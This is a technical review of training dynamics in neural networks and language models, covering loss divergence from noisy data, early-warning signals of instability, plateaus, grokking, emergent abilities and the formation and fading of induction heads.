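Engineers have long suspected that bad training data makes large runs diverge. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding random tokens to a clean corpus. They trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, with 20 seeds per setting. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. No run diverged at any model size when they used the same settings with clean data.

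Noise caused divergence, and some kinds were much worse than others. Noise drawn from a set of five tokens was worse than noise drawn from the whole vocabulary, although it hardly mattered which five. Inserting noise between the real tokens was worse than overwriting them. Larger models diverged more often, mostly because they were deeper. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs when 5% of its tokens were noise. Chance also mattered a great deal. Two of four runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with 15% noise diverged, though the runs differed only in their seed.

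A diverged loss curve doesn't show whether noise or a high learning rate was responsible, and the two need different fixes. To tell them apart, Zhang and colleagues trained two groups of 540-million-parameter models without QK-Norm. One group trained on clean data at learning rates from 0.0325 to 0.0525, and the other trained on data with 30% to 70% noise at a learning rate of 0.0185. They chose these ranges so that the two groups diverged about equally often, then compared the largest attention logits at step 1,000, about when the earliest run diverged.

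| | High learning rate | Noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| Largest logit above which some seeds diverged | about 4,000 | about 1,800 |
| Size of the weights | larger, and growing with the learning rate | smaller, and not growing with the amount of noise |

Even when noise made every run diverge, the largest logits stayed below 4,000. The same two thresholds held for models with 1.5 and 2.8 billion parameters, and for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. So if a run diverged with its largest logit between 1,800 and 4,000, the data was probably the cause.

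Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two failures have distinct mechanisms, but their results also suggest some overlap. The logits grew in both cases, and with noisy data QK-Norm prevented every divergence, even at 70% noise. Noise and a high learning rate may destabilise attention in different ways but cause divergence through the same layers. All the noisy runs also had a lower learning rate, which could explain some of the gap between the thresholds. Noisy runs at several learning rates would help to separate the two effects.

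Engineers also cannot simply copy these numbers to another run. Wortsman and colleagues found a threshold of 10,000 at step 2,000, a difference that Zhang and colleagues attribute to the earlier measurement and shorter training. Large logits can also be normal. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured a finished model and found that clipping at 100 would shrink about 27 heads that are "large by design". The test is also of little use for models with QK-Norm, which removes most of the growth the test relies on.

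### Warnings before the loss rises

If the cause of a failure builds up slowly, engineers should in principle be able to detect it early. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training*, compare the inputs of a layer with the direction that its weight matrix amplifies most, the principal singular vector. For each input h and principal direction u, they calculate

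SA = h·u / (‖h‖‖u‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between them. In a healthy layer, some inputs in a batch give positive values and others give negative ones. If nearly all the values have the same sign, the layer is amplifying most inputs in the same way. Qiu and colleagues show that, in a simplified network whose inputs line up very closely with u, each training step then strengthens this amplification.

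Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, start from a known fault and work out where it should first have a lasting effect. Their main example is FlashAttention, a fast method of computing attention that never stores the full table of logits, so monitoring the largest logit takes substantial extra computation. At low precision, FlashAttention's rounding errors can be biased, so they tend to push the weights in the same direction. Over n steps, a bias adds up in proportion to n, while random errors grow only as √n. A bias a hundredth the size of the random errors therefore has an equal cumulative effect after 10,000 steps.

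Huang and colleagues look for this build-up in the change in the weights over the last 500 steps, W(t) − W(t−500). They measure how evenly the change is spread over directions, because a biased error should concentrate it in a few. They do the same for the change in the product of the query and key weights, since attention depends on these weights only through their product.

| Monitor and model | Warning visible | Loss rises | Origin of the fault |
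|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral alignment, GPT-2 | by step 6,671 | about step 11,000 | known failure of low-precision FlashAttention |
| Spectral alignment, Qwen2.5-0.5B | by step 76 | about step 647 | learning rate five times that of the stable run |
| Weight changes, 8-billion-parameter model, severe fault | by step 15,000 | about step 19,000 | injected |
| Weight changes, same model, milder fault | by step 35,000 | about step 36,000 | injected |

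Only the first of these failures arose without anyone provoking it. Users of a public training program had reported it under ordinary settings. The warning came more than 4,000 steps before the failure. Over the 90 steps that Qiu and colleagues examined most closely, the gradient in the affected layer shrank, which would have looked reassuring.

However, they already knew that both runs would fail, and they chose which layers to examine based on abnormal growth in the weights. In the GPT-2 run, this growth became apparent only around step 8,000, after the warning. An engineer who didn't know this in advance would have to watch every layer. Two failures, each compared with a stable run, don't show how often a healthy layer would trigger a false alarm.

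Huang and colleagues injected their faults by cutting digits from two of the numbers used to compute attention gradients. The severe fault was clearly visible in the difference between two checkpoints 500 steps apart, but barely visible in a single checkpoint. At step 15,000, the stable rank, a measure of spread, was 51% of its healthy value for that difference and 96% for the weights themselves.

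The comparison needs a healthy run for reference, because normal changes can also be concentrated in a few directions. Developers of the largest models rarely have a second run. It would also be hard to choose a threshold for an alarm, as the mildest injected fault shows. It made the change in the query-key product 9.9% more concentrated than normal at step 35,000, but the paper reports no rise in the loss for that run.

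Huang and colleagues also monitored the router, the small layer that picks sub-networks for each token in a mixture-of-experts model. They measured the entropy of its choices, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many sub-networks and close to zero when one dominates. Without a loss term that balances the load, higher learning rates made the entropy fall earlier and further. The paper gives no consistent interval between this fall and a failure of the run. The router's entropy does help locate faults. Under the severe attention fault, it differed from normal by less than 0.6% at step 15,000, while the spread of changes in the query-key product was about 13% below normal.

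In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) combine many such signals into one summary and report that it departs from normal before training collapses. But they injected the disturbances themselves and identified the pattern afterwards, and they say they are not claiming to predict failures.

Wortsman and colleagues' forecast for the 4.8-billion-parameter model is better evidence that prediction is possible, because they made it before training the model. They predicted whether a larger model would fail, not when a run already under way would. They used the same approach to look for problems that nobody had yet described. Gradients got smaller as models and learning rates grew, and were approaching 10⁻⁸, the usual value of Adam's ε. Once gradients are that small, ε makes the steps much too short. In a 4.8-billion-parameter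 model at a learning rate of 0.3, lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss, while raising it to 10⁻⁶ made the run diverge. Bai and colleagues had prevented a spike by raising ε, so the same change can prevent one failure and cause another.

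## Plateaus and sudden improvement

Spikes and divergence show up as a rise in the loss. When the loss levels off, it is harder to tell whether the run has failed, because the weights may still be changing in useful ways that barely affect the loss. In one simple kind of network, theorists can calculate exactly how long such a plateau lasts.

### A plateau with an exact solution

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied linear networks that multiply the input by one weight matrix and then by another. What such a network has to learn splits into modes. A mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two go together in the training data. Under the assumptions listed below, each mode has its own pair of weights and trains independently of the other modes:

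τ dw₁/dt = w₂(s − w₁w₂)

τ dw₂/dt = w₁(s − w₁w₂)

Here τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. With s = 1, these are the gradient-flow equations of the two-weight network. Let a = w₁w₂, the strength that the network has learned so far. If w₁ and w₂ start out equal, they stay equal, and a obeys

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow at the start, when a is small, and again at the end, when s − a is small. From a starting value a₀, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

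a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ))

It reaches half of s at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1). Suppose the data contain one mode of strength 4 and another of strength 1, and both start from 0.001. The first reaches half strength at 1.04τ and the second at 3.45τ. The loss, ½(4 − a)² for the strong mode plus ½(1 − a)² for the weak one, falls in two drops:

| Time | Strong mode (s = 4) | Weak mode (s = 1) | Loss |
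|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 8.50 |
| 0.5τ | 0.05 | 0.003 | 8.28 |
| 1τ | 1.71 | 0.007 | 3.12 |
| 1.5τ | 3.90 | 0.020 | 0.49 |
| 2τ | 4.00 | 0.052 | 0.45 |
| 3τ | 4.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4τ | 4.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 5τ | 4.00 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

Between 1.5τ and 2τ, the loss falls by only about 7%, but the weak mode grows by a factor of 2.6. The loss depends on 1 − a, so it barely changes while a is tiny. Someone who stopped the run at 2τ would see that the network had learned only the strong mode, and might well conclude that it could not learn the weak one.

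The wait depends on the starting weights and the learning rate. If both modes start from a millionth instead of a thousandth, they reach half strength at 1.90τ and 6.91τ. Halving the learning rate doubles τ and therefore the number of steps. Saxe and colleagues point out that the only local minima in these networks are the best solutions. The other points where the gradient vanishes are saddles, from which some direction still leads downhill, so when the loss flattens short of the best fit, the network is moving slowly past a saddle.

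The exact solution assumes whitened inputs (uncorrelated, with equal variance), steps small enough to approximate gradient flow, and starting weights that are equally large in both layers and aligned with the modes. The alignment keeps the modes from interfering with one another. To check how much alignment matters, Saxe and colleagues simulated a linear network trained from small random weights on 32 items arranged in a hierarchy. They also trained a nonlinear network on the same data. Both networks followed the predicted curves reasonably well, with some delay, but the researchers warn that the agreement for nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

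### Hidden progress in nonlinear networks

Sparse parity is a harder test because it gives no credit for partial answers. The network receives a string of n bits and must determine whether the number of ones among k particular bits is even or odd, without being told which k. A guess based on the wrong set of bits has no correlation with the right answer. One might therefore expect training to be a random search for the right set.

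In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found several signs that training does not search blindly during a plateau. A blind search is more likely to first succeed at the very beginning than at any later point, but they saw no early successes in a million runs. Runs with the same starting weights but different random batches took similar amounts of time, so training time depended mostly on the starting weights. While the loss and accuracy stayed flat, the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily.

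Their explanation is that the average gradient differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits, and training amplifies the difference. For a simplified network with k of at least 3, they prove that under gradient flow on large problems, the error is at least 49%, barely better than guessing, for nearly all the time before convergence.

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) changed the length of a plateau. They trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence, modulo 17. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell. The network had already learned the first output, which is a copy of the first input, but it mostly repeated the same token for the later outputs. Meanwhile, the share of its attention on the right inputs gradually rose.

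When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the right inputs by ten during training, the network converged sooner. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 prolonged the plateau. They also retrained the network with the embeddings and attention layer fixed at their final values, and the plateau disappeared. Supplying the final versions of the other layers instead didn't help. This is good evidence that learning where to attend was the bottleneck. Gopalani and Hu found similar repetition early in the training of the language models Pythia and OLMo, but did not show that slow attention learning causes plateaus in those models.

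### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early and only much later starts to get unseen examples right. Power, Burda and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Grokking* (2022). They trained a small transformer on half of all the equations for division modulo 97. Its training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half took close to a million steps to reach the same level and barely improved in the first 100,000. The loss on unseen equations rose for most of those 100,000 steps. By the usual standards of machine learning, the network was overfitting and there was no reason to continue training.

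The delay was longest when training data was scarce. In a related task, when 25–30% of the equations were available for training, training on one percentage point fewer increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, however, the networks memorised their training examples but did not generalise within the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the equations.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what one such network was doing in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). It was a one-layer transformer that received two numbers from 0 to 112 and had to output their sum modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing by 113). They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs with AdamW and strong weight decay, using all the training pairs at each step. The network soon memorised those pairs, but its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%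 only after about 10,000 epochs.

The finished network treats numbers as angles. It converts x and y into sines and cosines, combines them with trigonometric identities to get the sines and cosines of the summed angle, and gives each candidate answer z a score made of terms of the form

cos(2πk(x + y − z)/113)

Each term is largest when z is the correct answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. This network used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the same wrong answer scores only 1.4.

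Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by editing the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. They then turned these edits into two progress measures, which they computed throughout training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept, and it shows how well the trigonometric method works on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the five are removed, and it shows how well the network can do without that method, mainly by memorising.

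| Epochs | Phase | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | memorisation | falls | high | high | falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | circuit formation | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | cleanup | low | falls suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The network therefore developed its eventual method over about 8,000 epochs, while both ordinary loss curves were flat. Test performance jumped only in the third phase, when the method was in place and weight decay was removing the memorised answers that interfered with it. The sum of squared weights fell throughout the last two phases, and grokking took longer with less weight decay, which supports this account. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the networks did not grok.

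### When grokking fails

It was not obvious why weight decay should be necessary. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that in many cases rounding errors prevented grokking when weight decay was absent. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can lower the loss by making all its logits larger. With two classes, if the correct logit is 5 higher than the other, the loss is 0.0067. Doubling both logits cuts the loss to 0.00005 without changing any predictions. Prieto and colleagues measured the updates after memorisation and found that they increasingly pointed in the direction that scales up the logits.

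The softmax denominator, scaled so that the correct token contributes 1, is 1 + e^(−m), where m is the lead of the correct logit over all the others combined. As m grows past about 16.6, 32-bit arithmetic rounds this sum to exactly 1. The correct token then has a probability of exactly 1, and its logit gets no gradient.

Prieto and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 113 without weight decay. With enough data, the networks began to generalise, then stopped when the gradients of many examples vanished. The gradients vanished later with 64-bit arithmetic, and with less data they vanished before any generalisation. Setting the correct-answer gradients to zero stopped learning in much the same way. Replacing softmax with a function that grows more slowly than an exponential allowed the networks to grok without weight decay. Their weights grew substantially as they grokked, so grokking does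 not require weights to shrink.

That replacement changes the loss as well as the rounding, so the improvement might come partly from the new loss. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by rewriting the calculation so that it never adds the tiny term to 1. The loss is mathematically the same, but its gradient is accurate. On a² + b² modulo 97, without weight decay, the standard version reached 61% test accuracy before a loss spike cut it to 23%, while the corrected version reached 85%.

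These spikes involve the same delay in Adam's v that Bai and colleagues studied. Once every example in a batch has passed the rounding limit, the gradients nearly vanish, so v is far too small when a few examples slip back below the limit and their gradients return. With the usual weight decay and Adam's default ε of 10⁻⁸, the lead m would settle at about 18.4, just beyond the 32-bit limit. With ε at 10⁻⁷, m settles at about 16.1 and the spikes do not occur.

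Rounding explains why some runs never generalise, but not why successful runs generalise late. Prieto and colleagues attribute the delay to the growth of the logits. They built an optimiser that removes the part of the gradient pointing along the current weights, and in one task the network then reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no initial period of overfitting. But this change also affects how fast the weights grow, and therefore the size of each step relative to the weights, so it may help in ways other than limiting the logits. Barron and colleagues say that such long delays between fitting the training data and generalising are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

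Other explanations are based on the size or geometry of the weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, linked grokking to the overall size of the weights and used this link to produce grokking on images, language and molecules. Luo and Gagné (2026), in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, picture the memorising solutions as a shell around a core of generalising ones, and calculate how long training takes to reach the core. However, *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) notes that penalties favouring sparse or low-rank solutions also produce grokking, so weight size cannot be the only factor. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, even found grokking in linear regression.

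*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) suggests that the accounts are hard to reconcile because fitting the training data, learning the right feature and reaching high test accuracy are separate events, and different delays between them can produce similar curves. In the paper's simple model, irrelevant leftovers can hold test accuracy down after the network has nearly learned the right feature, much as the memorised answers did in Nanda and colleagues' network. According to *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), nobody has yet proposed a unified explanation.

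A network that has memorised its training data but does no better than chance on new data may be building a general method, or rounding may have stopped it from learning. The accuracy curves look the same in both cases. An engineer can identify the second case by counting the training examples for which the gradient for the correct answer is exactly zero, but needs to know the numerical precision of the run as well as its weights.

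### Jumps created by the scoring rule

Some sudden improvements have a simpler cause, which is the way researchers score a model's answers. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that scoring explains many of these jumps in ability.

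Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if all ten are right, which happens with probability p¹⁰:

| Probability per token | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 1 |
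| 1.0 | 100% | 0 |

Per-token accuracy rises by the same amount from each row to the next, but the first step adds half a percentage point to the exact-match score and the final step adds 65. On a test with 100 questions, the first two models would usually score zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3 models of different sizes. Accuracy at adding four-digit numbers jumped as the models got larger, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. On the benchmark collection BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and an all-or-nothing score for multiple choice.

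Their argument concerns jumps with model size, but the calculation applies equally if p rises during training. A jump in accuracy between two checkpoints is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change inside the network. The jumps described above are stronger evidence because they also appear in smooth measures. The linear network's drops are in its squared error. Cross-entropy falls sharply in Gopalani and Hu's network, as does test loss in Nanda and colleagues' grokking run.

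The evidence for language models is more mixed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and a similar test, C-Eval. Accuracy began to improve once the training loss fell below a certain level. At the same level, so did the probability given to the correct answer and the Brier score, a smooth measure of prediction error. This shows that the turning point is not just an effect of all-or-nothing scoring, although the improvement that starts there may be gradual.

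Sharp differences between runs can also appear under a smooth measure such as loss. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) randomly reinitialized the final attention layer and output layer of a 500-million-parameter language model, then trained it further on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 seeds. Some models scored close to zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, while the others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. The models also fell into two groups when scored by their loss, so the split did not come from the scoring rule.

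With more MMLU data or a larger model, all the seeds finally scored around or above chance. In related experiments on addition, the share of successful seeds mostly rose gradually with model size, even where the most common score jumped. Someone who trained only one model at each size could therefore get a lucky seed and wrongly conclude that the ability appears suddenly at that size.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly concludes that the choice of score explains some jumps, but that sharp transitions also appear in continuous measures, in the losses on single examples and in internal representations. It remains unclear which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

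### Progress measures and hindsight

Whether an improvement looks sudden also depends on the measure in grokking. Schaeffer and colleagues could compute their smooth measure from the models' outputs, but Nanda and colleagues had to look inside the finished network to find theirs. Computing the restricted loss at epoch 5,000 requires knowing which five of the 56 possible frequencies the network would end up using, and someone watching the run at the time would not have known that.

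Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures apply only to small networks on one task, and that they cannot predict when the jump will come. Some of their other measures rely less on hindsight but are less informative. One tracks how concentrated the network's weights are on a few frequencies, without specifying which ones beforehand, but it rose sharply only during the cleanup phase, when the test loss was already falling.

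A measure that works for one network may not work for another. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that a good measure for modular addition differed from a good one for multiplication. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that even networks trained on the same task, modular addition, learn different circuits when their hyperparameters differ.

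Smooth scores for language models raise a similar problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that researchers may identify a smooth score only after seeing the jump, and that the all-or-nothing result is often what matters in practice. For example, a program that is 95% correct may not run.

A few measures do not require a finished network. Gopalani and Hu worked out from the task which inputs the network should attend to. Barak and colleagues needed even less, because they measured how far each weight had moved, which can be computed at any step. They chose this measure because, according to their theory, the early gradients already single out the relevant bits. Both tasks are simple enough for researchers to know the solution in advance. When they don't know it, they usually have to start from the finished network.

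The final weights also need to be studied alongside the training history, because the finished addition network's trigonometric method doesn't show that the network first memorised its training pairs.

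## Internal structures that form, compete and disappear

The addition network's memorised answers were a transient structure, meaning an internal mechanism that forms during training and later weakens or disappears. Language models form such structures too. Researchers have blocked, delayed or supplied some of them during training, which shows what depends on them more reliably than observing when they form and disappear.

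### Attention heads that follow grammar

Saphra's example of a language model whose grammar improved just after an internal structure formed comes from an experiment she worked on, reported in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023). The team trained BERT, which learns by filling in missing words. In fully trained models of this kind, some attention heads follow grammatical relations. In "builds ugly nests", for example, one head might link the adjective to its noun while another links the verb to its object.

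Chen and colleagues measured how well these links matched the real grammar of a sentence. For each type of relation, they picked the head whose strongest links were most often correct, then calculated the overall accuracy. They tested grammatical ability separately with BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs. The model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence ("These patients do respect themselves") a higher probability than the incorrect one ("These patients do respect himself"), so guessing scores 50%.

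The loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000 with all three seeds. The heads' accuracy rose sharply at the start of this drop and then levelled off. BLiMP scores jumped slightly later, while the loss was still falling. The jumps also appeared under continuous measures, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them.

Finished models give no hint of this connection. Across 25 public BERT models that differ only in their seed, the accuracy of the heads did not correlate with BLiMP scores. To test for a causal link, Chen and colleagues changed the training loss:

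loss = usual loss + λ × (total attention between grammatically linked words)

For each linked pair, the total counts only the head with the strongest attention. A positive λ suppresses the grammatical heads and a negative λ promotes them. The results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds, were:

| Grammatical heads | Usual loss | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
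| suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

With constant suppression, neither the heads nor the jump in grammar appeared. Chen and colleagues conclude that complex grammatical abilities depend on these heads. But a score of 67% is still well above chance, and they acknowledge that the model eventually found other ways to handle some of the grammar. The penalty may also have affected some closely related structure. This is less of a worry because when they changed when the heads formed, the jump in grammar moved too and still came afterwards.

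The heads also seem to compete with a different strategy. When a penalty suppressed them, the loss fell sharply at around step 6,000, earlier than usual, which suggests that the model was learning this alternative. Lifting the penalty before that drop let the heads form sooner and more strongly than in an ordinary run. After much longer suppression, they never showed their usual sudden rise, even with the penalty gone. The worst time to lift the penalty was when the model was partway through learning the alternative.

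A brief delay helps only slightly. Chen and colleagues chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest loss of the durations they tried, which probably overstates the benefit, and the benefit was no longer significant after longer training. The heads' failure to recover from long suppression is more informative, because it shows that the order of events affected which structure the model ended up with.

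### Induction heads

BERT predicts missing tokens, whereas most current language models predict the next token. Many of these next-token models contain induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. If B followed A earlier and A appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B.

This takes two attention heads in different layers. A previous-token head in the earlier layer adds to each token information about the token before it. The induction head in the later layer uses this information to find a token that came after an earlier A, and copies that token to the output. In a story about Mrs Dursley, the second "Mrs" would therefore raise the probability of "Dursley".

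In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tracked the formation of these heads in 34 transformers. They measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to make better predictions without changing the weights, as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed constant. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on.

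Induction heads formed in the same period. The loss curve has a visible bump there, where loss briefly fell unusually fast. No scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay coincided with it. For the larger models, the bump came 1–2% of the way through training.

As expected, on the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" after earlier mentions of the family. They became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

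Something else could have caused both changes. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the models may have been learning to pass information between layers in general, which would make many mechanisms possible at once. They therefore changed the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads. They replaced each token's attention key with a mixture of its own key and the previous token's:

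new key(j) = s × key(j) + (1 − s) × key(j − 1)

The model learns s, a value between 0 and 1. With this change, a token's key already contains information about the previous token, so the model no longer needs a separate previous-token head. One-layer models, which normally show neither the bump nor much in-context learning, acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before.

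In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. These experiments are strong evidence that in-context learning in small models depends on induction heads. For the largest models, Olsson and colleagues did not run this test and had as few as 15 checkpoints per run, so the evidence there is mostly that induction heads form at about the same time as in-context learning improves.

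### Why induction heads appear suddenly

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied a two-layer attention-only transformer to find the cause of the abruptness. Each training sequence showed two labelled images of handwritten characters, then a third image of one of those two characters, which the network had to label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so memorising them was useless.

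The network soon learned to pick one of the two labels in its input, which gave 50% accuracy. After a plateau, accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99% as induction heads formed. To find out which parts of the mechanism delayed the others, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping, in which they supplied some parts in working order from the first training step and trained only the rest.

When they supplied the previous-token head, the network still improved suddenly, and the drop in loss took about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. When they supplied everything needed to find the right label, the network learned to copy it to the output smoothly, with no plateau. Further combinations led them to three parts that have to develop together:

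- the previous-token head
- the match between the query and the right key
- the copying of the label to the output

Each part improves roughly exponentially when learned alone. The two-weight network shows why the parts behave differently when learned together. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so both grow slowly at first if they start small. If w₂ is fixed at 1, w₁ approaches 1 exponentially and the plateau disappears. Singh and colleagues use the same idea with a product of three vectors.

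The three parts also explain why some datasets delay the jump. Matching, but not copying, took longer to learn when the data had more kinds of character, while copying, but not matching, took much longer when it had more labels.

The finished network had several induction heads, although one was enough to solve the task. Removing any head except the strongest barely changed accuracy, because the others compensated. Training with only one of these heads also worked, but took longer. The extra heads therefore seem to have sped up training, an effect that removing them afterwards would not reveal.

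### In-context learning that fades

The random labels in that experiment forced the network to use the context. If the labels never change, the network can also memorize them. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers on data with fixed labels, using 1,600 kinds of character and 20 images of each. Every sequence contained eight labelled images followed by an unlabelled one. Three of the eight showed the same kind of character as the unlabelled image, so the network could answer correctly either by finding the label in the context or by remembering it.

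To tell the two strategies apart, they tested the networks on sequences with the labels replaced by 0 and 1, whose meaning the networks could learn only from the context. Accuracy on this test rose well above 50%, then fell back over tens of millions of training steps. Accuracy slowly increased on sequences with no matching image in the context, where the network had to rely on its weights. The training loss kept falling throughout, so it didn't reveal that an ability was disappearing. Earlier experiments in the same setting had stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning had peaked.

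In-context learning lasted longer in wider networks, but not reliably in deeper ones. It also lasted longer with more kinds of character, and when some characters were much more common than others, as some words are in natural language. However, it never appeared when a few characters were too dominant.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was the most effective remedy. At moderate strengths it kept in-context learning from fading throughout the experiments, though the networks then stored few answers in their weights. The fading is roughly the opposite of grokking, since memorised answers replace a more general method, but regularisation favours the general method in both cases. Weight decay on only the attention layers did not stop the fading, but weight decay on the image encoder or the other transformer layers reduced it. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that the two strategies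 compete for capacity, since earlier work had located stored facts mainly outside the attention layers.

They did not test large language models. They suggest that the number and uneven frequency of words may be why nobody had reported the effect there.

### Two strategies that share parts

In a follow-up two years later, the strategy that replaced in-context learning turned out not to be simple recall. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, used a two-layer attention-only network with 12,800 kinds of character and two labelled images per sequence. Suppose that in training, character X always has label 24 and Y always has 25. The table shows how each strategy would answer when the final image is an X:

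| Labelled images in the context | Copying from the context | Recall alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 24, Y = 25 (as in training) | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| X = 0, Y = 1 | 0 | 24 | guess |
| X = 25, Y = 24 | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| V = 24, Z = 25 | guess | 24 | 24 |
| Y = 25, Z = 26 | guess | 24 | guess |

The trained networks ended up with the hybrid. They had stored which label belongs to which character, but could use this only if the label was somewhere in the context. They barely did better than chance on sequences like the one in the last row.

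The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, while the balance shifted towards the hybrid. To find out what had changed, Singh and colleagues combined layers from different checkpoints. Putting the final second layer into earlier checkpoints barely changed their behaviour, except at the very start of training. Freezing the first layer stopped the behaviour from changing. The induction heads in the second layer had therefore remained after in-context learning was lost. The switch came from the first layer, whose heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to the current one.

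The hybrid also helps in-context learning form, because the two share a second layer. On data that only in-context learning could solve, the network got stuck on a long plateau. When Singh and colleagues gave it the second layer of a network that had already switched to the hybrid, it learned quickly.

That layer might have been useful because of an earlier period of in-context learning. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a network trained on data that only the hybrid could solve. Its second layer helped if they took it from a point between 9.8 and 31.5 million sequences into training, but not from earlier or later. Once the hybrid had fully formed, switching to data that allowed both strategies did not bring in-context learning back. A network can apparently learn to use its context only while the shared parts exist and the competing strategy has not fully formed.

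Singh and colleagues reproduced this with a small mathematical model:

loss = (‖a₀⊗b₀⊗c₀ − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖d₀⊗b₀⊗c₀ − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

The symbol ⊗ stands for all the products of the vectors' entries, and the subscript 0 marks target values. The vector a belongs to in-context learning, d belongs to the hybrid, and both strategies use b and c. The last term penalises having a and d at the same time. Because μ is positive, only the hybrid can reduce the loss to zero, but d has 160 entries, while the other vectors have 20 each, and takes longer to learn. In simulations, a is almost fully learned and then returns to zero as d grows.

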